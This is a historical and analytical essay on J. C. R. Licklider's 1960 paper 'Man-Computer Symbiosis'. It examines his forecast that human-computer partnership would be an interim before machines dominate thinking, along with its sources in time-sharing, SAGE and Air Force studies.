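# Licklider's 1960 Forecast That Human-Computer Partnership Would Be an Interim Before Machines Think Alone

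## Licklider, the computers of 1960 and the forecast in outline

*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, is an eight-page paper on how people and computers might think together. It appeared in March 1960 in the first volume of an engineering journal, the *IRE Transactions on Human Factors in Electronics*. Licklider wanted a computer that a person could work with as with a colleague, each supplying what the other lacks, and he called this arrangement man-computer symbiosis. In one paragraph near the start, he forecast that the partnership would be an interim stage, perhaps a long one, and that machines would eventually dominate thinking on their own.

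Readers have mostly remembered Licklider's 1960 paper for its idea of human-computer partnership. In his preface to Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), Robert Taylor, who wrote a later paper with Licklider, credited the 1960 paper with guiding decades of computer research but did not mention its forecast that the partnership would be temporary.

### A psychologist among computers

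Licklider (1915–1990) came to computing from the study of hearing. For his doctorate, which he took at the University of Rochester in 1942, he measured how animals' brains responded to tones. He spent the war at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, where the practical problem was that aircrews could barely understand their radios. In *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Fano singles out his discovery from those years that listeners could understand a surprising amount of heavily distorted speech. Licklider had clipped the speech waves so severely that little remained except the points where the wave crossed zero.

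Licklider moved to MIT in 1950 and was drawn into air defence almost at once. A study there called for twenty physicists and one psychologist, and he was the psychologist. The study led to the Lincoln Laboratory, whose engineers fed radar signals into a digital computer and displayed the results on large screens. Human controllers watched the screens, pointed at aircraft with a light gun and directed the fighters. (The Air Force's full-scale version was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.) So the first powerful digital computer Licklider saw up close responded to its user immediately, with a picture, which was something most users of large computers in the 1950s did not have.

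His own research pushed him the same way. He was using analog computers, which represent quantities by continuously varying voltages, to model how the brain handles sound, and found them too inflexible. In 1957 he left MIT for Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a small acoustics consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the understanding that the firm would buy him a digital machine. He told the historians Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that the first one took two and a half days to run a model that his analog equipment solved thirty times a second, and made errors on the way. Its replacement was the prototype of the PDP-1, a small transistorised computer with a screen, and it suited him far better. Rheingold (1985) quotes him describing the experience as "a kind of religious conversion".

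Licklider and Fano both date the PDP-1's arrival at BBN to 1959. According to the Computer History Museum, BBN bought it in 1961, but that may refer to the production machine, since the manufacturer let BBN use the prototype while the production machine was being built. If the 1959 date is right, Licklider had used the PDP-1 for some months at most when he wrote the paper. According to a note on the paper's first page, the journal received the manuscript on 13 January 1960 and a revision five days later, and the Air Force paid for most of the background work.

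In October 1962 Licklider went to the Pentagon as the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Fano, who ran one of the largest projects the office funded, says that Licklider launched there the research programme he had outlined in 1960. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, notes that no other federal agency had as large a budget for computer research. Licklider therefore had public funds to bring about the era of partnership less than three years after predicting it.

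### Waiting for the printout

In 1960 people ordinarily used large computers through batch processing. A user punched a program and its data into paper cards and handed them to the computer centre's staff. Walden and Van Vleck (2011), in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, describe how MIT processed these jobs in the early 1960s. An auxiliary machine copied the cards onto magnetic tape. The main computer read one job at a time from that tape, ran it alone until it finished or ran out of time, and wrote the output to a second tape, which the auxiliary machine printed. The user came back later for the printout.

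Computing centres used batch processing because computers were expensive. A top IBM scientific machine of the mid-1960s sold for about $3.5 million. Batch processing kept such a machine busy but did much less for the people waiting for results. MIT's centre opened in 1957 and by the following year had more work than it could handle, partly because a new program usually failed several times before it worked and had to rejoin the queue after each failure.

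In a memorandum dated 1 January 1959, *A Quick Service Computer*, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who was then at MIT, put the time between handing in a job and getting a result at 3 to 36 hours (McCarthy, 1959). He then imagined a faulty program of 500 instructions that takes three minutes to run. In that time the machine could execute seven million instructions, or each line of the program 14,000 times, though a programmer stepping through the code by hand would rarely need to run any line more than ten times. The machine spent most of its time converting numbers between formats and reading and writing tape and cards. The programmer also asked for printouts of perhaps a thousand entries from the computer's memory in order to look at twenty, because nobody could tell beforehand which twenty would show the mistake.

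Licklider illustrated the same complaint with the example of a commander directing a battle with a computer's help. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. It produces a sheet of paper twenty feet long, full of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation. The battle ends before the second step of the planning begins.

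The computer in this story ran for less than six minutes in a week or more, so one ten times as fast would have saved the commander about five minutes. He needed a different kind of access to the machine, as did a scientist who did not yet know quite what to ask. A batch program had to provide in advance for every turn the calculation might take. If something unforeseen came up, the run stopped until a person extended the program.

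### Time-sharing

The obvious solution was to let one person work directly at the computer, as Licklider did with the PDP-1. On a large machine this was too expensive, because the computer sat idle while its user thought. Time-sharing avoided this waste by letting many people use one computer at once, each from a separate typewriter. In his *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), McCarthy defined time-sharing as a system in which each user can behave as though in sole control of a computer.

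*An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) describes a supervisor program that runs each user's program for a short burst, then moves to the next, so that everyone gets a turn about every fifth of a second. That is roughly human reaction time, so a user with a small request notices no gap. If *n* people want service at the same moment, each gets on average 1/*n* of the computer's speed. This slows them little while they are correcting programs, since most of their requests then are trivial. Users soon grew so accustomed to quick replies that they found a delay of even a fraction of a minute exasperating.

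Licklider's scheme depended on people sharing computers, because a large computer in 1960 was too fast and too costly for cooperative thinking with one person. He listed this mismatch first among the obstacles to symbiosis. He pictured "thinking centers", ten or fifteen years ahead, that would combine the functions of a library with those of a shared computer and connect to one another over wide-band lines.

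In his March 1960 paper, Licklider wrote that time-sharing systems were under active development, which was fair, but MIT did not demonstrate its system until November 1961. That system had a few typewriters attached and kept users' programs on magnetic tape while they waited their turn. McCarthy recalled that BBN's small system on the PDP-1 came in the summer of 1962, although Licklider thought it was probably 1960. Licklider also admitted that the machine was so weak that there was little to share. His group divided the screen into quarters and gave one to each person, mainly to show that it could be done.

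IPTO began to fund time-sharing on a large scale, and by Kita's count eight of the first nine organisations it funded in 1963 were doing related work. Leading people in computing called time-sharing a waste of machine time and government money. According to Fano, Licklider answered that industry could produce more computers on demand, but nobody could produce more creative, competent people that way.

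### What "artificial intelligence" covered

The forerunners of the machines that Licklider expected to take over one day were a small set of experimental programs. His paper uses "artificial intelligence", then a phrase only a few years old, for programs that prove theorems, solve puzzles and problems, play chess, or recognise patterns such as printed characters. He cited a dozen papers and said there were too many for a complete list. His favourite example was Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704, which proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. Each program worked in one narrow area. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had set out to loosen that restriction with their "general problem solver", and Licklider thought they might succeed.

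Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, gave a cooler description some months later in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (January 1961). He wrote that a visitor looking for these celebrated machines would find a few that proved rather undistinguished theorems, a few that played games and occasionally beat their designers, and some that could tell hand-printed letters apart. He also explained why progress was hard. A computer can in principle solve any well-defined problem by trying every possibility, but a complete search of chess would involve some 10<sup>120</sup> move choices, far beyond any conceivable hardware. A useful program therefore needs rules of thumb for deciding what to try, which researchers had to find. Minsky nevertheless thought it quite possible that intelligent machines would dominate the coming era.

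Later in his paper, Licklider discusses programs that work out their own procedures for reaching a goal. He says their achievements so far were not "substantively important" and amounted to demonstrations in principle. His forecast about machines therefore rested on where he thought the work was heading, since nothing that ran in 1960 came close to what he predicted.

### The forecast in four claims

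Put plainly, Licklider's forecast comes to this:

1. Machines may in due course outdo the human brain in most of the functions that people now regard as the brain's alone.
2. In the distant future, machines alone will dominate thinking.
3. Before that there will be a fairly long interim, in which people and computers working closely together make the main intellectual advances.
4. Intellectually, those years should be the most creative and exciting that humanity has known.

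He was not equally confident in all of these claims. He called the first "entirely possible", which commits him to little. He conceded the second in half a sentence to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and offered no separate case for it. He stated the third with a plain "will", and it was the claim he knew most about, having spent years working on how people and machines interact. The fourth uses "should" and reads partly as a hope.

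In his concession, Licklider used the word "cerebration", which means thinking. He was conceding that machines would do the best intellectual work, and he did not address there whether they would hold political or legal authority over anyone. "Machines alone" means that no person takes part in the thinking. This goes well beyond his first claim, since a machine that is better than a brain at most things might still gain from a partner who is better at the rest.

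The third claim is the easiest to check against events because it can fail in either direction. The interim would never have begun if people had gone on making the main advances without computers, and it ends once machines make them unaided. Licklider put its length at roughly 15 years, based on an Air Force study group's estimate, but allowed that it might be 10 or 500. The interim had not started when he wrote in 1960. He said that many systems then combined people and machines, but that none was a man-computer symbiosis.

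## What Licklider meant by symbiosis

Licklider borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology and used it in a narrow sense, so he could say in 1960 that no man-computer symbiosis existed, although thousands of people already used computers. He began with the example of the fig tree and the wasp *Blastophaga*. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, its only pollinator, and the wasp depends on the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds in the fig's ovary.

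A fig is a hollow structure with its flowers on the inside. *Local ecological factors, not interference competition, drive the foundress number* describes the exchange between figs and wasps. When a fig's flowers are ready, it gives off a scent that attracts a female wasp. She pushes through an opening so narrow that she loses her wings and most of her antennae. She lays eggs in some of the flowers and smears others with pollen from the fig where she hatched. A few weeks later, the pollinated flowers produce seeds and new wasps emerge from the ones with eggs.

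Licklider took his general definition of symbiosis from Webster's dictionary: "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms". In computing, this means a person and a computer work through a problem together so closely that each responds to what the other has just done, and each does what the other does badly. He treated this partnership as one small class of human-machine system and spent the next page distinguishing it from related kinds.

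### Extension, semi-automatic systems and full automation

In older machinery, the operator supplied the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion of success, and the machine only extended the operator's arm or eye. Power shovels and telescopes are examples. Licklider called this "mechanically extended man", a phrase from the title of a 1954 paper by J. D. North, who ran the British aircraft maker Boulton Paul. Such a system contains only one kind of organism, helped by equipment.

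Automation had since reversed this relationship. Licklider wrote that in some large computer-centred systems, machines had replaced most of the people, and those who remained were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems semi-automatic and suggested that North might call them "humanly extended machines". They were not symbiotic, because their designers had originally wanted them to run without people. An observer could easily miss this difference, since a person and a computer work on the same task in both cases, often at the same screen.

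The passage names no system, but Licklider had made the same complaint about SAGE, the air-defence network, in an oral report for an Air Force study in November 1958. He said its planners had planned SAGE as a largely automatic system and had brought in its many operators mainly for tasks that proved impractical for the computer. He thought SAGE gave no preview of the partnership he wanted, because it was too much a case of people helping a machine.

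SAGE's engineers described the operators more generously. Each of about thirty direction centres had over a hundred officers and airmen, most of them at consoles connected to a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. In *Sage*, an account from the late 1950s, Everett, Zraket and Bennington wrote that many tasks remained "better performed by the man". People recognised certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than any computer of the day. They also made the tactical judgments, such as identifying an aircraft or committing weapons. But the first task the engineers listed was relaying the computer's output by telephone or radio. They explained that SAGE used voice lines where automatic transmission was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible.

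Both descriptions seem fair, but for different people in the building. An airman reading the computer's output over the radio filled a gap in the automation. An officer choosing weapons with the help of a picture that the computer had filtered for that console, and could redraw on request, was much closer to what Licklider had in mind. Everett and colleagues mention that the computer could also show an operator an urgent display unasked, and that a small second screen could show why it had rejected the operator's action. Later in the 1960 paper, Licklider used SAGE as a favourable example because it already suggested courses of action to its users. His criticism concerned how the planners had divided the work, and it does not fit every job at the consoles.

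Full automation removes the operator, though it still serves people outside the system who want the bomber intercepted or the payroll computed. Licklider granted that every man-made system helps someone in this sense, so he compared the arrangements by the role of the operator inside the system. In a symbiosis, the operator leads the thinking and the computer contributes to it.

### Two aims

Licklider wanted the partnership for two kinds of work that the computers of his day handled badly. The first was formulative thinking, or working out what the problem is. He cited a remark he attributed to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that the question is not "What is the answer?" but "What is the question?" Licklider accepted that a person who could fully state a problem beforehand did not need symbiosis. But many problems are very hard to think through in advance. People can solve them faster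 by trial and error, following their intuition while the computer reveals flaws in the reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution. Other problems cannot be formulated at all without a computer's help.

The second aim was to use computers in decisions that cannot wait, like those of the commander whose printout arrived after the battle. Licklider called the two aims closely related. A person in a fast-moving situation has no time to define the problem fully in advance, and usually learns what to ask next from the last answer.

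Licklider did not think everyone needed such a partner. He guessed that the head of a company would want one "only as an avocation", because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. Specialists could use the computer and report back. But a military commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision, which would leave too little time to brief a programmer.

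### The 1957 self-study

Both aims rest on the assumption that a computer would improve thinking if it could take part in it. Licklider saw that this assumption needed some support, and offered a study of himself as evidence. Factory engineers had long used time-and-motion studies to record how long each part of a job takes, but he could find nothing comparable for scientific or technical work. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what "one moderately technical person" did during the hours he regarded as work.

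When Licklider tracked how he spent his working time, he soon found that he was mainly keeping records, so he gave up the detail he had planned. The resulting picture of his work still "gave me pause", he wrote. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, to decide or to learn something he needed to know. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but saw the relations immediately when the graphs were finished. Once he had to compare six experimental results on how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data and then only a few seconds finding what he wanted to know.

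In 1988 Licklider gave Aspray and Norberg another example, from his student Jerry Elkind's work on how people follow a moving target by hand. Elkind's results filled a hundred or so sheets of graph paper, too many to see at once. He and Licklider marked every data point with a heavy blob, spread the sheets on the floor beneath a mezzanine and looked down from above, and the pattern was obvious. Licklider told the interviewers that the 1960 paper was largely about dividing such work with a computer, "mainly heuristic versus algorithmic", where the heuristic part needs judgment and rules of thumb and the algorithmic part is whatever one can see exactly how to program.

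The 85 per cent figure is weak evidence. Licklider studied only himself, and he changed jobs that same year partly to get a digital computer. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate and that his own pattern might not be typical, though he feared it was. The figure also depends on what counts as preparation. His list of "essentially clerical or mechanical" activities includes searching, calculating and plotting, but also working out the logical consequences of a set of assumptions, which a mathematician might well call thinking. Reclassifying that item would lower the figure by an unknown amount, since Licklider gave no breakdown.

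He did not calculate what a computer would save, but the figure allows a rough estimate. Take 100 hours of work, of which 85 are preparation and 15 are thinking proper. If machines remove four fifths of the preparation, 17 hours of it remain. The job then takes 15 + 17 = 32 hours, a gain of about 3.1 times. If machines remove all the preparation, the job takes 15 hours, and the gain reaches its limit of about 6.7 times. In general, if preparation takes up a share *p* of the time and machines remove a fraction *r* of it,

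gain = 1 / (1 − *pr*).

At the limit the person is the whole of the remaining delay. A faster plotter or a larger memory would save nothing more.

This ceiling depends heavily on the share of time spent on preparation, the number Licklider was least able to measure. The ceiling would be 5 times if preparation took 80 per cent of the time and 10 times if it took 90 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the computer creates no new work for its user. That is doubtful, because Licklider's 85 per cent included instructing the assistant, and computers need instructions too. If machines did all the preparation for a 100-hour job but the user spent 10 hours directing them and checking the results, the job would take 25 hours, and the gain would drop from 6.7 times to 4.

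Licklider also cared about which problems he could take on, which counting hours on a fixed job doesn't measure. He found that his choice of what to attempt depended, to an embarrassing extent, on "clerical feasibility, not intellectual capability". With a computer to do the plotting, he might have taken on problems he had been avoiding.

### The division of labour

The self-study suggested which work a person might hand to a computer. To argue that the computer could do it, and that the person would still have plenty to do, Licklider compared the two as pieces of equipment. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", meaning that they take in and give out information slowly and with errors, but he noted that they have very many internal channels active at once. Computers were very fast and very accurate but performed only one or a few elementary operations at a time. People could change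 their own plans in response to new information, while computers followed their programs. He warned that such generalisations were hazardous because machines were becoming more capable almost daily, but he thought the differences he described were essentially right.

Set side by side, the roles he expected look like this:

| The person | The computer |
|---|---|
| Sets the goals and supplies the motivation, "at least in the early years" | Does the routine clerical work that fills the intervals between decisions |
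| Forms hypotheses | Converts hypotheses into models and tests them against data |
| Asks questions and thinks of mechanisms, procedures and models | Answers questions, simulates the mechanisms, carries out the procedures and displays the results |
| Remembers that somebody did relevant work around 1947, and roughly where it appeared | Retrieves information, transforms data and plots graphs |
| Defines the criteria and judges the computer's contributions | Makes elementary evaluations of proposed actions when there is enough basis for formal statistics |
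| Handles very improbable situations and fills gaps that no program covers | Diagnoses, matches patterns and recognises relevance where it profitably can, in a secondary role |

Improbable situations are on the list because, as Licklider pointed out, their combined probability is often too high to neglect. If a system can suffer 1,000 independent kinds of mishap, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance on a given day, the chance of at least one that day is nearly 10 per cent. Programmers cannot write a routine for every mishap, so somebody must be able to improvise. This role is awkward for Licklider because it resembles the leftover work he disliked in semi-automatic systems. He even called it one of the operator's most important functions in the systems of his day. In his symbiosis, however, the same person also sets the goals and forms the hypotheses.

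Licklider gave the person and the computer unequal roles. The person makes the "approximate and fallible, but leading, contributions", and the computer has "a clearly secondary status" in recognising what is relevant. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, nonetheless credits him with a vision of "deep, co-equal partnership", partly because he wanted to think with a computer as one does with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". He wrote this at the end of the battle example to argue that person and machine would have to be coupled much more tightly, and he did not say there that the two would have equal standing. He also compared working with the computer at a shared drawing surface to working with another engineer, one who was a precise draftsman and a lightning calculator.

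Licklider expected the roles of person and computer to overlap. If both come up with relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests the action the person already favoured, an analyst would struggle to say who contributed what. In an unpublished draft of August 1957, he had gone further, writing that there was little reason to confine either party to the area that seemed at first to be its own. The table is best read as a description of people and computers as they were around 1960.

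### Courses and goals

Licklider thought that the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. Part of the difficulty was that instructions to computers specify what he called courses, while instructions to people specify goals. A program lays down each step and the order of the steps. Someone instructing a person says or implies why the task is worth doing and supplies a criterion for knowing when it is done.

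Licklider observed that few people would leave Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. Paraphrasing Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, he said that travellers keep trying to decrease the amount by which they are not yet in the smog. They compare their position with the goal, correct part of the difference and compare again. This approach suits people who are still formulating a problem, because they cannot give a computer steps they do not yet know.

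Licklider saw two ways of getting there. One was research, still at the demonstration stage, on programs that find their own way to a goal. The other, simpler way was for programmers to write many short routines in advance, which the user would call by name and string together while working, like the words and phrases of speech. A scientist could fetch some data, smooth them, plot them, dislike the look of the curve and try another. The computer would still follow a course rather than pursue a goal, but the scientist, who knows the goal, would choose that course a piece at a time. Licklider noted that people had rather neglected this second approach, apparently because such a language would be of little use on the computers they had.

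The simpler approach needs a person at every step, which makes it a natural basis for partnership. The other approach relies on programs that can work out their own steps toward a goal. As research improves these programs, they become easier to work with but also need less from their users along the way.

*Symbiotic AI* (Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from explicit commands to systems in which users define high-level goals directly, and asks how designers can keep the user "as the primary agent" during that shift. Licklider described people setting both goals and criteria, but users often state a goal without a criterion. Someone who asks a language model for a good summary may discover what they mean by "good" only after seeing a bad one. They are still formulating the problem, and Licklider wanted computers to help with that.

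### A calculator, an autopilot and a chatbot

A pocket calculator instantly does the kind of work that Licklider wanted to hand over, but it is still a mechanical extension, because its user has already formulated the problem, chosen the operation and decided what the result is for. It extends arithmetic as other tools extend the arm or the eye. The line between such an extension and symbiosis is not sharp, since calculating and plotting make up much of what Licklider's own computer was to do. Someone who tries one assumption after another in a spreadsheet, and looks at each result before choosing the next, meets his definition or comes very near it, even though a calculator could perform every step. The spreadsheet is fast enough, and shows enough of the whole, that the user can start to change the questions in response to the results.

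A machine can accept goals and act in real time without being a partner in Licklider's sense. An aircraft autopilot does both. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot works the controls to reduce the difference between those settings and the aircraft's actual path, as Licklider's traveller did on the way to Los Angeles. But the pilot and the autopilot do not think anything through together. The pilot hands over a well-defined task, watches, and takes it back on the rare occasions when something happens that the autopilot cannot handle. This automates only part of the job, so the arrangement is semi-automatic rather than symbiotic.

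A chatbot that drafts while a person approves is much harder to classify. *ChatGraPhT* (2025), which presents an interface for branching conversations with a language model, suggests that such models now appear to offer "precisely Licklider's intimate association". The paper cites studies of knowledge workers who use them for brainstorming, structuring content and reframing problems. Reframing a problem is formulative thinking, and a conversation in ordinary language allows the quick exchange that batch computing lacked. If a writer reads a draft, realises that it answers the wrong question and asks a better one, the arrangement fits Licklider's definition well.

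An office might use the same chatbot to draft letters, with a clerk who approves two hundred a day and hardly ever changes one. The clerk is there because the firm does not trust the program to send letters by itself, or because a rule forbids it. This is a humanly extended machine, however friendly the conversation. The definition therefore classifies ways of working, and the same product can be symbiotic or not depending on whether the person's contribution changes the direction of the work.

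Licklider did not provide for a case between these two, in which the chatbot proposes the hypotheses and the person tests and judges them. The dictionary definition covers it, because two dissimilar parties still think together and each may make up for the other's weaknesses. His division of labour does not cover it, because the machine now makes the leading contributions. Whether a modern arrangement of this kind is "Licklider's symbiosis" therefore depends on whether the definition or the division of labour matters more. The definition seems the better choice, because he expected machines to improve and had been reluctant to set fixed boundaries between human and machine work.

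### How far the fig tree goes

Licklider compared the partnership between humans and computers to that of the fig tree and the wasp, which cannot live without each other. Within a page, however, he expected computers to outgrow their human partners. If he had meant the comparison to apply in every respect, his forecast would contradict it.

The contradiction comes more from the example than from the word. The definition Licklider took from Webster's does not require the partners to depend on each other for survival, and neither does Merriam-Webster's current definition of *symbiosis*. Biologists use the term more broadly still. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* cites the botanist Anton de Bary's definition, "the living together of unlike organisms", and applies it to parasites as well as to partners that both benefit. Dependence is a separate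 matter. *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* calls a symbiosis obligate if at least one partner cannot complete its life cycle alone, even if the other can, and facultative if neither strictly requires the other.

The computer was the dependent partner in man-computer symbiosis from the start. People had been thinking without computers for a very long time, but a computer in 1960 did nothing useful until somebody programmed it and gave it a problem. Licklider forecast that computers would eventually stop depending on people, at least for thinking.

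This kind of dependence can end in nature too, even among figs. Growers have long kept common-type fig trees, which, according to *Analysis of genetic diversity of Tunisian caprifig (Ficus carica L.) accessions*, develop fruit without pollination. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Polyembryonic or Apomictic Seeds Enable Fig Trees to Establish New Populations*, found that a wild species, *Ficus gasparriniana*, can also produce offspring without pollination. They kept plants in a Shanghai greenhouse, more than 500 kilometres from the species' natural range, with no male flowers and no wasps that could pollinate them. The plants still set seed, from embryos that grew out of the mother plant's tissue. The seeds germinated, and two years later the seedlings bore fertile seeds of their own. Nothing suggests that the wasps could likewise do without the tree.

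A laboratory experiment with bacteria comes closer to the sequence that Licklider forecast. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, used two strains of *E. coli*, each unable to make an amino acid that the other supplied. In ordinary conditions, both strains were still present after about 80 generations. The researchers then exposed 48 mixed populations to a lethal level of salt and another 48 to a toxic chemical. Of these, 37 populations under salt and 41 under the chemical crashed and then recovered. In every population that recovered, the same strain had evolved a way to bypass its missing step and become self-sufficient, and the other strain had disappeared.

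The parallel is loose. The bacteria escaped by random mutation, under a stress that would otherwise have killed them, while computers improve because people set out to improve them. Licklider also predicted only that the human partner would no longer be needed for the best thinking, not that it would disappear. But the experiment shows that two partners that cannot live apart can later separate, with only one of them becoming independent. His forecast is therefore at least consistent with the biology he borrowed from.

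Licklider probably meant to borrow much less of the analogy. He never returned to the fig tree after the opening of the paper, and he repeated the phrase about dissimilar organisms only once, to point out that mechanically extended man contains only one. For that he needed two different kinds of contributor, closely joined and more productive together than apart. The tree and the wasp both get offspring from their partnership, but he did not say what the computer would get from working with people. He also did not expect the partnership to be permanent. *Local ecological factors, not interference competition, drive the foundress number* estimates that figs and their wasps have been partners for about 75 million years, while Licklider gave people and computers perhaps 15 years.

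## How long the interim was supposed to last

Licklider based his 15-year figure on the work of a "multidisciplinary study group" examining the Air Force's future research problems. The group, he wrote, had estimated that it would be 1980 before artificial intelligence let machines alone do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance". That left 20 years from 1960. He allowed "say, five years" to develop man-computer symbiosis and 15 to use it.

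In the next sentence he loosened the estimate: "The 15 may be 10 or 500". If symbiosis still arrived in 1965, its period of use could end anywhere from 1975 to 2465. He gave no odds. The lower figure is a third less than 15 years, while the upper is about 33 times as long. The 500 seems to be an admission that nobody knew, but the 10 reads more like an estimate, and he did not consider anything much shorter.

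Licklider did not vary his five-year estimate for development, although he knew it was uncertain too. He said the equipment was not available and nobody had written the programs. If development took ten years and the 1980 date held, ten years of use would remain, the same as in his low estimate.

### The study group behind the 1980 date

Licklider did not name the study group, and none of the 27 works he cites is a report by it. The most likely candidate is a special study he took part in. The National Academy of Sciences and the Air Research and Development Command, which ran the Air Force's research, held it over two summers. The encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* places it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1957 and 1958, and gives its subject only as "general". *Harnessing the Genie*, an official history, counts the Woods Hole summer studies among the Air Force's main technology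 forecasts, and a study of that kind fits Licklider's description well. They came between *Toward New Horizons*, which Theodore von Kármán's group of scientists wrote after the Second World War, and Project Forecast in 1964.

Better evidence comes from the November 1958 oral report in which Licklider complained about SAGE. He was speaking for the study's Committee on the Roles of Men in Future Air Force Systems. He told his audience not to expect machines to process intelligence, plan missions or control battles on their own soon. It would take 10 to 20 years, he said, before machines alone could do much "thinking or problem solving of military significance". He used the same words in 1960 when he reported the study group's estimate.

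So the outside authority in the 1960 paper was probably a group to which Licklider belonged, and he may have helped write the estimate. This is an inference, because the study had other committees and one of them could have arrived at 1980 separately. If the inference is right, the date gives his forecast much less independent support than a reader in 1960 would have assumed. It would have come from a group assigned to work out what humans would do in future Air Force systems, where Licklider was already arguing for a partnership.

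The two sets of numbers differ slightly. Ten to twenty years from 1958 is 1968 to 1978, just short of 1980. Licklider may have counted twenty years from 1960, or the study may have rounded its date. Either way, the published paper omits the lower figure. Under that figure, machines alone could have been doing much military thinking by 1968, only three years after symbiosis was ready. The full 1958 range leaves 3 to 13 years to use symbiosis, compared with 10 to 500 in the paper.

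Licklider does not explain in the paper why the interim had grown. The main new achievement in artificial intelligence that he mentions, Gelernter's 1959 geometry program, if anything suggested a shorter interim.

### Three possible endings

In that paragraph, Licklider described three events that could count as the end of the interim, but he gave a date for only one.

| Event | How Licklider put it in 1960 | When |
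|---|---|---|
| Military thinking by machines alone | Machines alone do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance" | 1980, from the study group |
| Superiority in most functions | Machines "outdo the human brain in most of the functions" people regard as its own | "in due course" |
| Dominance of thinking | He concedes "dominance" of cerebration to machines alone | "in the distant future" |

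The events could come years apart. If by 1980 the Air Force had programs that scheduled every refuelling stop for its bombers, assigned its interceptors and routed its spare parts, and no officer could improve on their answers, it could fairly claim that machines alone did much of its problem solving. Meanwhile, physicists would still be at consoles trying to work out what to ask, and the main intellectual advances might still come from them. Similarly, a machine could outdo people in most mental functions and still depend on a person for one it lacked, such as noticing which result was worth pursuing.

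Licklider defined the interim as ending when machines dominate thinking. But his 15 years end when machines can do much military thinking alone, and people could still make advances with computers after that.

The 1980 date works better as the earliest point at which machines might dominate thinking. Machines that did so would presumably do much of the military thinking too, so dominance should not come before machines could do military thinking alone. If the study group was right about 1980 and symbiosis was ready by 1965, the interim would last at least 15 years and possibly far longer. This makes some sense of Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years, because the interim could be shorter than 15 years only if the study group's date was too late or symbiosis took more than five years to develop, but it could be longer for many reasons.

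Licklider's phrases "distant future" and "fairly long interim" also fit machine dominance better than they fit 1980, which was only 20 years away. He turned 45 in the month the paper appeared and would have been 65 in 1980.

A more charitable explanation for the arithmetic is that the Air Force, the paper's main sponsor, would want to know how long a command system built around people would stay useful, and the military date was the right one for that purpose. But in the rest of his sentence, Licklider moved from Air Force systems to thinking in general without changing the date, calling the same years potentially the most creative "in the history of mankind".

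### The thinking center

The thinking centers that Licklider expected in 10 or 15 years would have opened between 1970 and 1975.

Licklider had been working on this idea since at least August 1957, when he drafted "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking" for the Air Force study. In the draft, each center has a large digital computer with a very extensive memory, which several people use at once. Telecommunication channels connect centers in related fields. A scientist can speak to the machine, type, write on a flat display with a stylus, or enter a curve and compare it with one the computer has drawn. SAGE's consoles already had some version of all these features except speech.

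The draft also lists the people a center would need, including scientists, engineers and other "thinkers", programmers, maintenance staff, and "impedance matchers", who would help the thinkers operate the equipment. (The name comes from engineering, where matching impedances lets power pass efficiently from one circuit to another.) Licklider included research on artificial intelligence among the steps toward building the system. He thought a machine made partly "in man's image" would be easier to connect to a person, so in 1957 he was counting on artificial intelligence to help bring the partnership about.

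Licklider's date for the center is hard to reconcile with the five years he allowed for developing symbiosis, because symbiosis on a large computer depended on sharing the machine. Perhaps he meant that a few laboratories would have a working symbiosis by 1965 and that the centers would later bring it to everyone else. In that case, most users would have had it for far less than 15 years before 1980. The table shows how many years of use each combination of his dates would allow.

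| Center opens | Machines alone by 1975 | Machines alone by 1980 | Machines alone by 2465 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1970 | 5 years | 10 years | 495 years |
| 1975 | 0 years | 5 years | 490 years |

If the centers came late and capable machines came early, the first center would open in the year its human users became unnecessary, at least for much military work. Licklider did not compare the two forecasts in the paper, and he may not have noticed how little time they could leave for the partnership.

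### Why build a temporary partnership?

Licklider allowed that the interim could last 10 years or 500. This uncertainty mattered less than it might seem for the decision he wanted from his sponsors, because a partnership does not have to last long to repay its cost.

Suppose that a system takes *D* years to build and that machines alone make it pointless after *T* years, counting from today. People can use it for *T* − *D* years. If each year of use is worth *b* and the system costs *C*, building it pays when

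*b*(*T* − *D*) > *C*, or *T* > *D* + *C*/*b*.

If *D* is Licklider's five years and the system costs as much as four years of use are worth, it pays whenever machines that think alone are more than nine years away. By Licklider's figures, they are 15, 20 or 505 years away. All of these are more than nine, so he could be wrong by centuries about when the interim ends without changing the decision.

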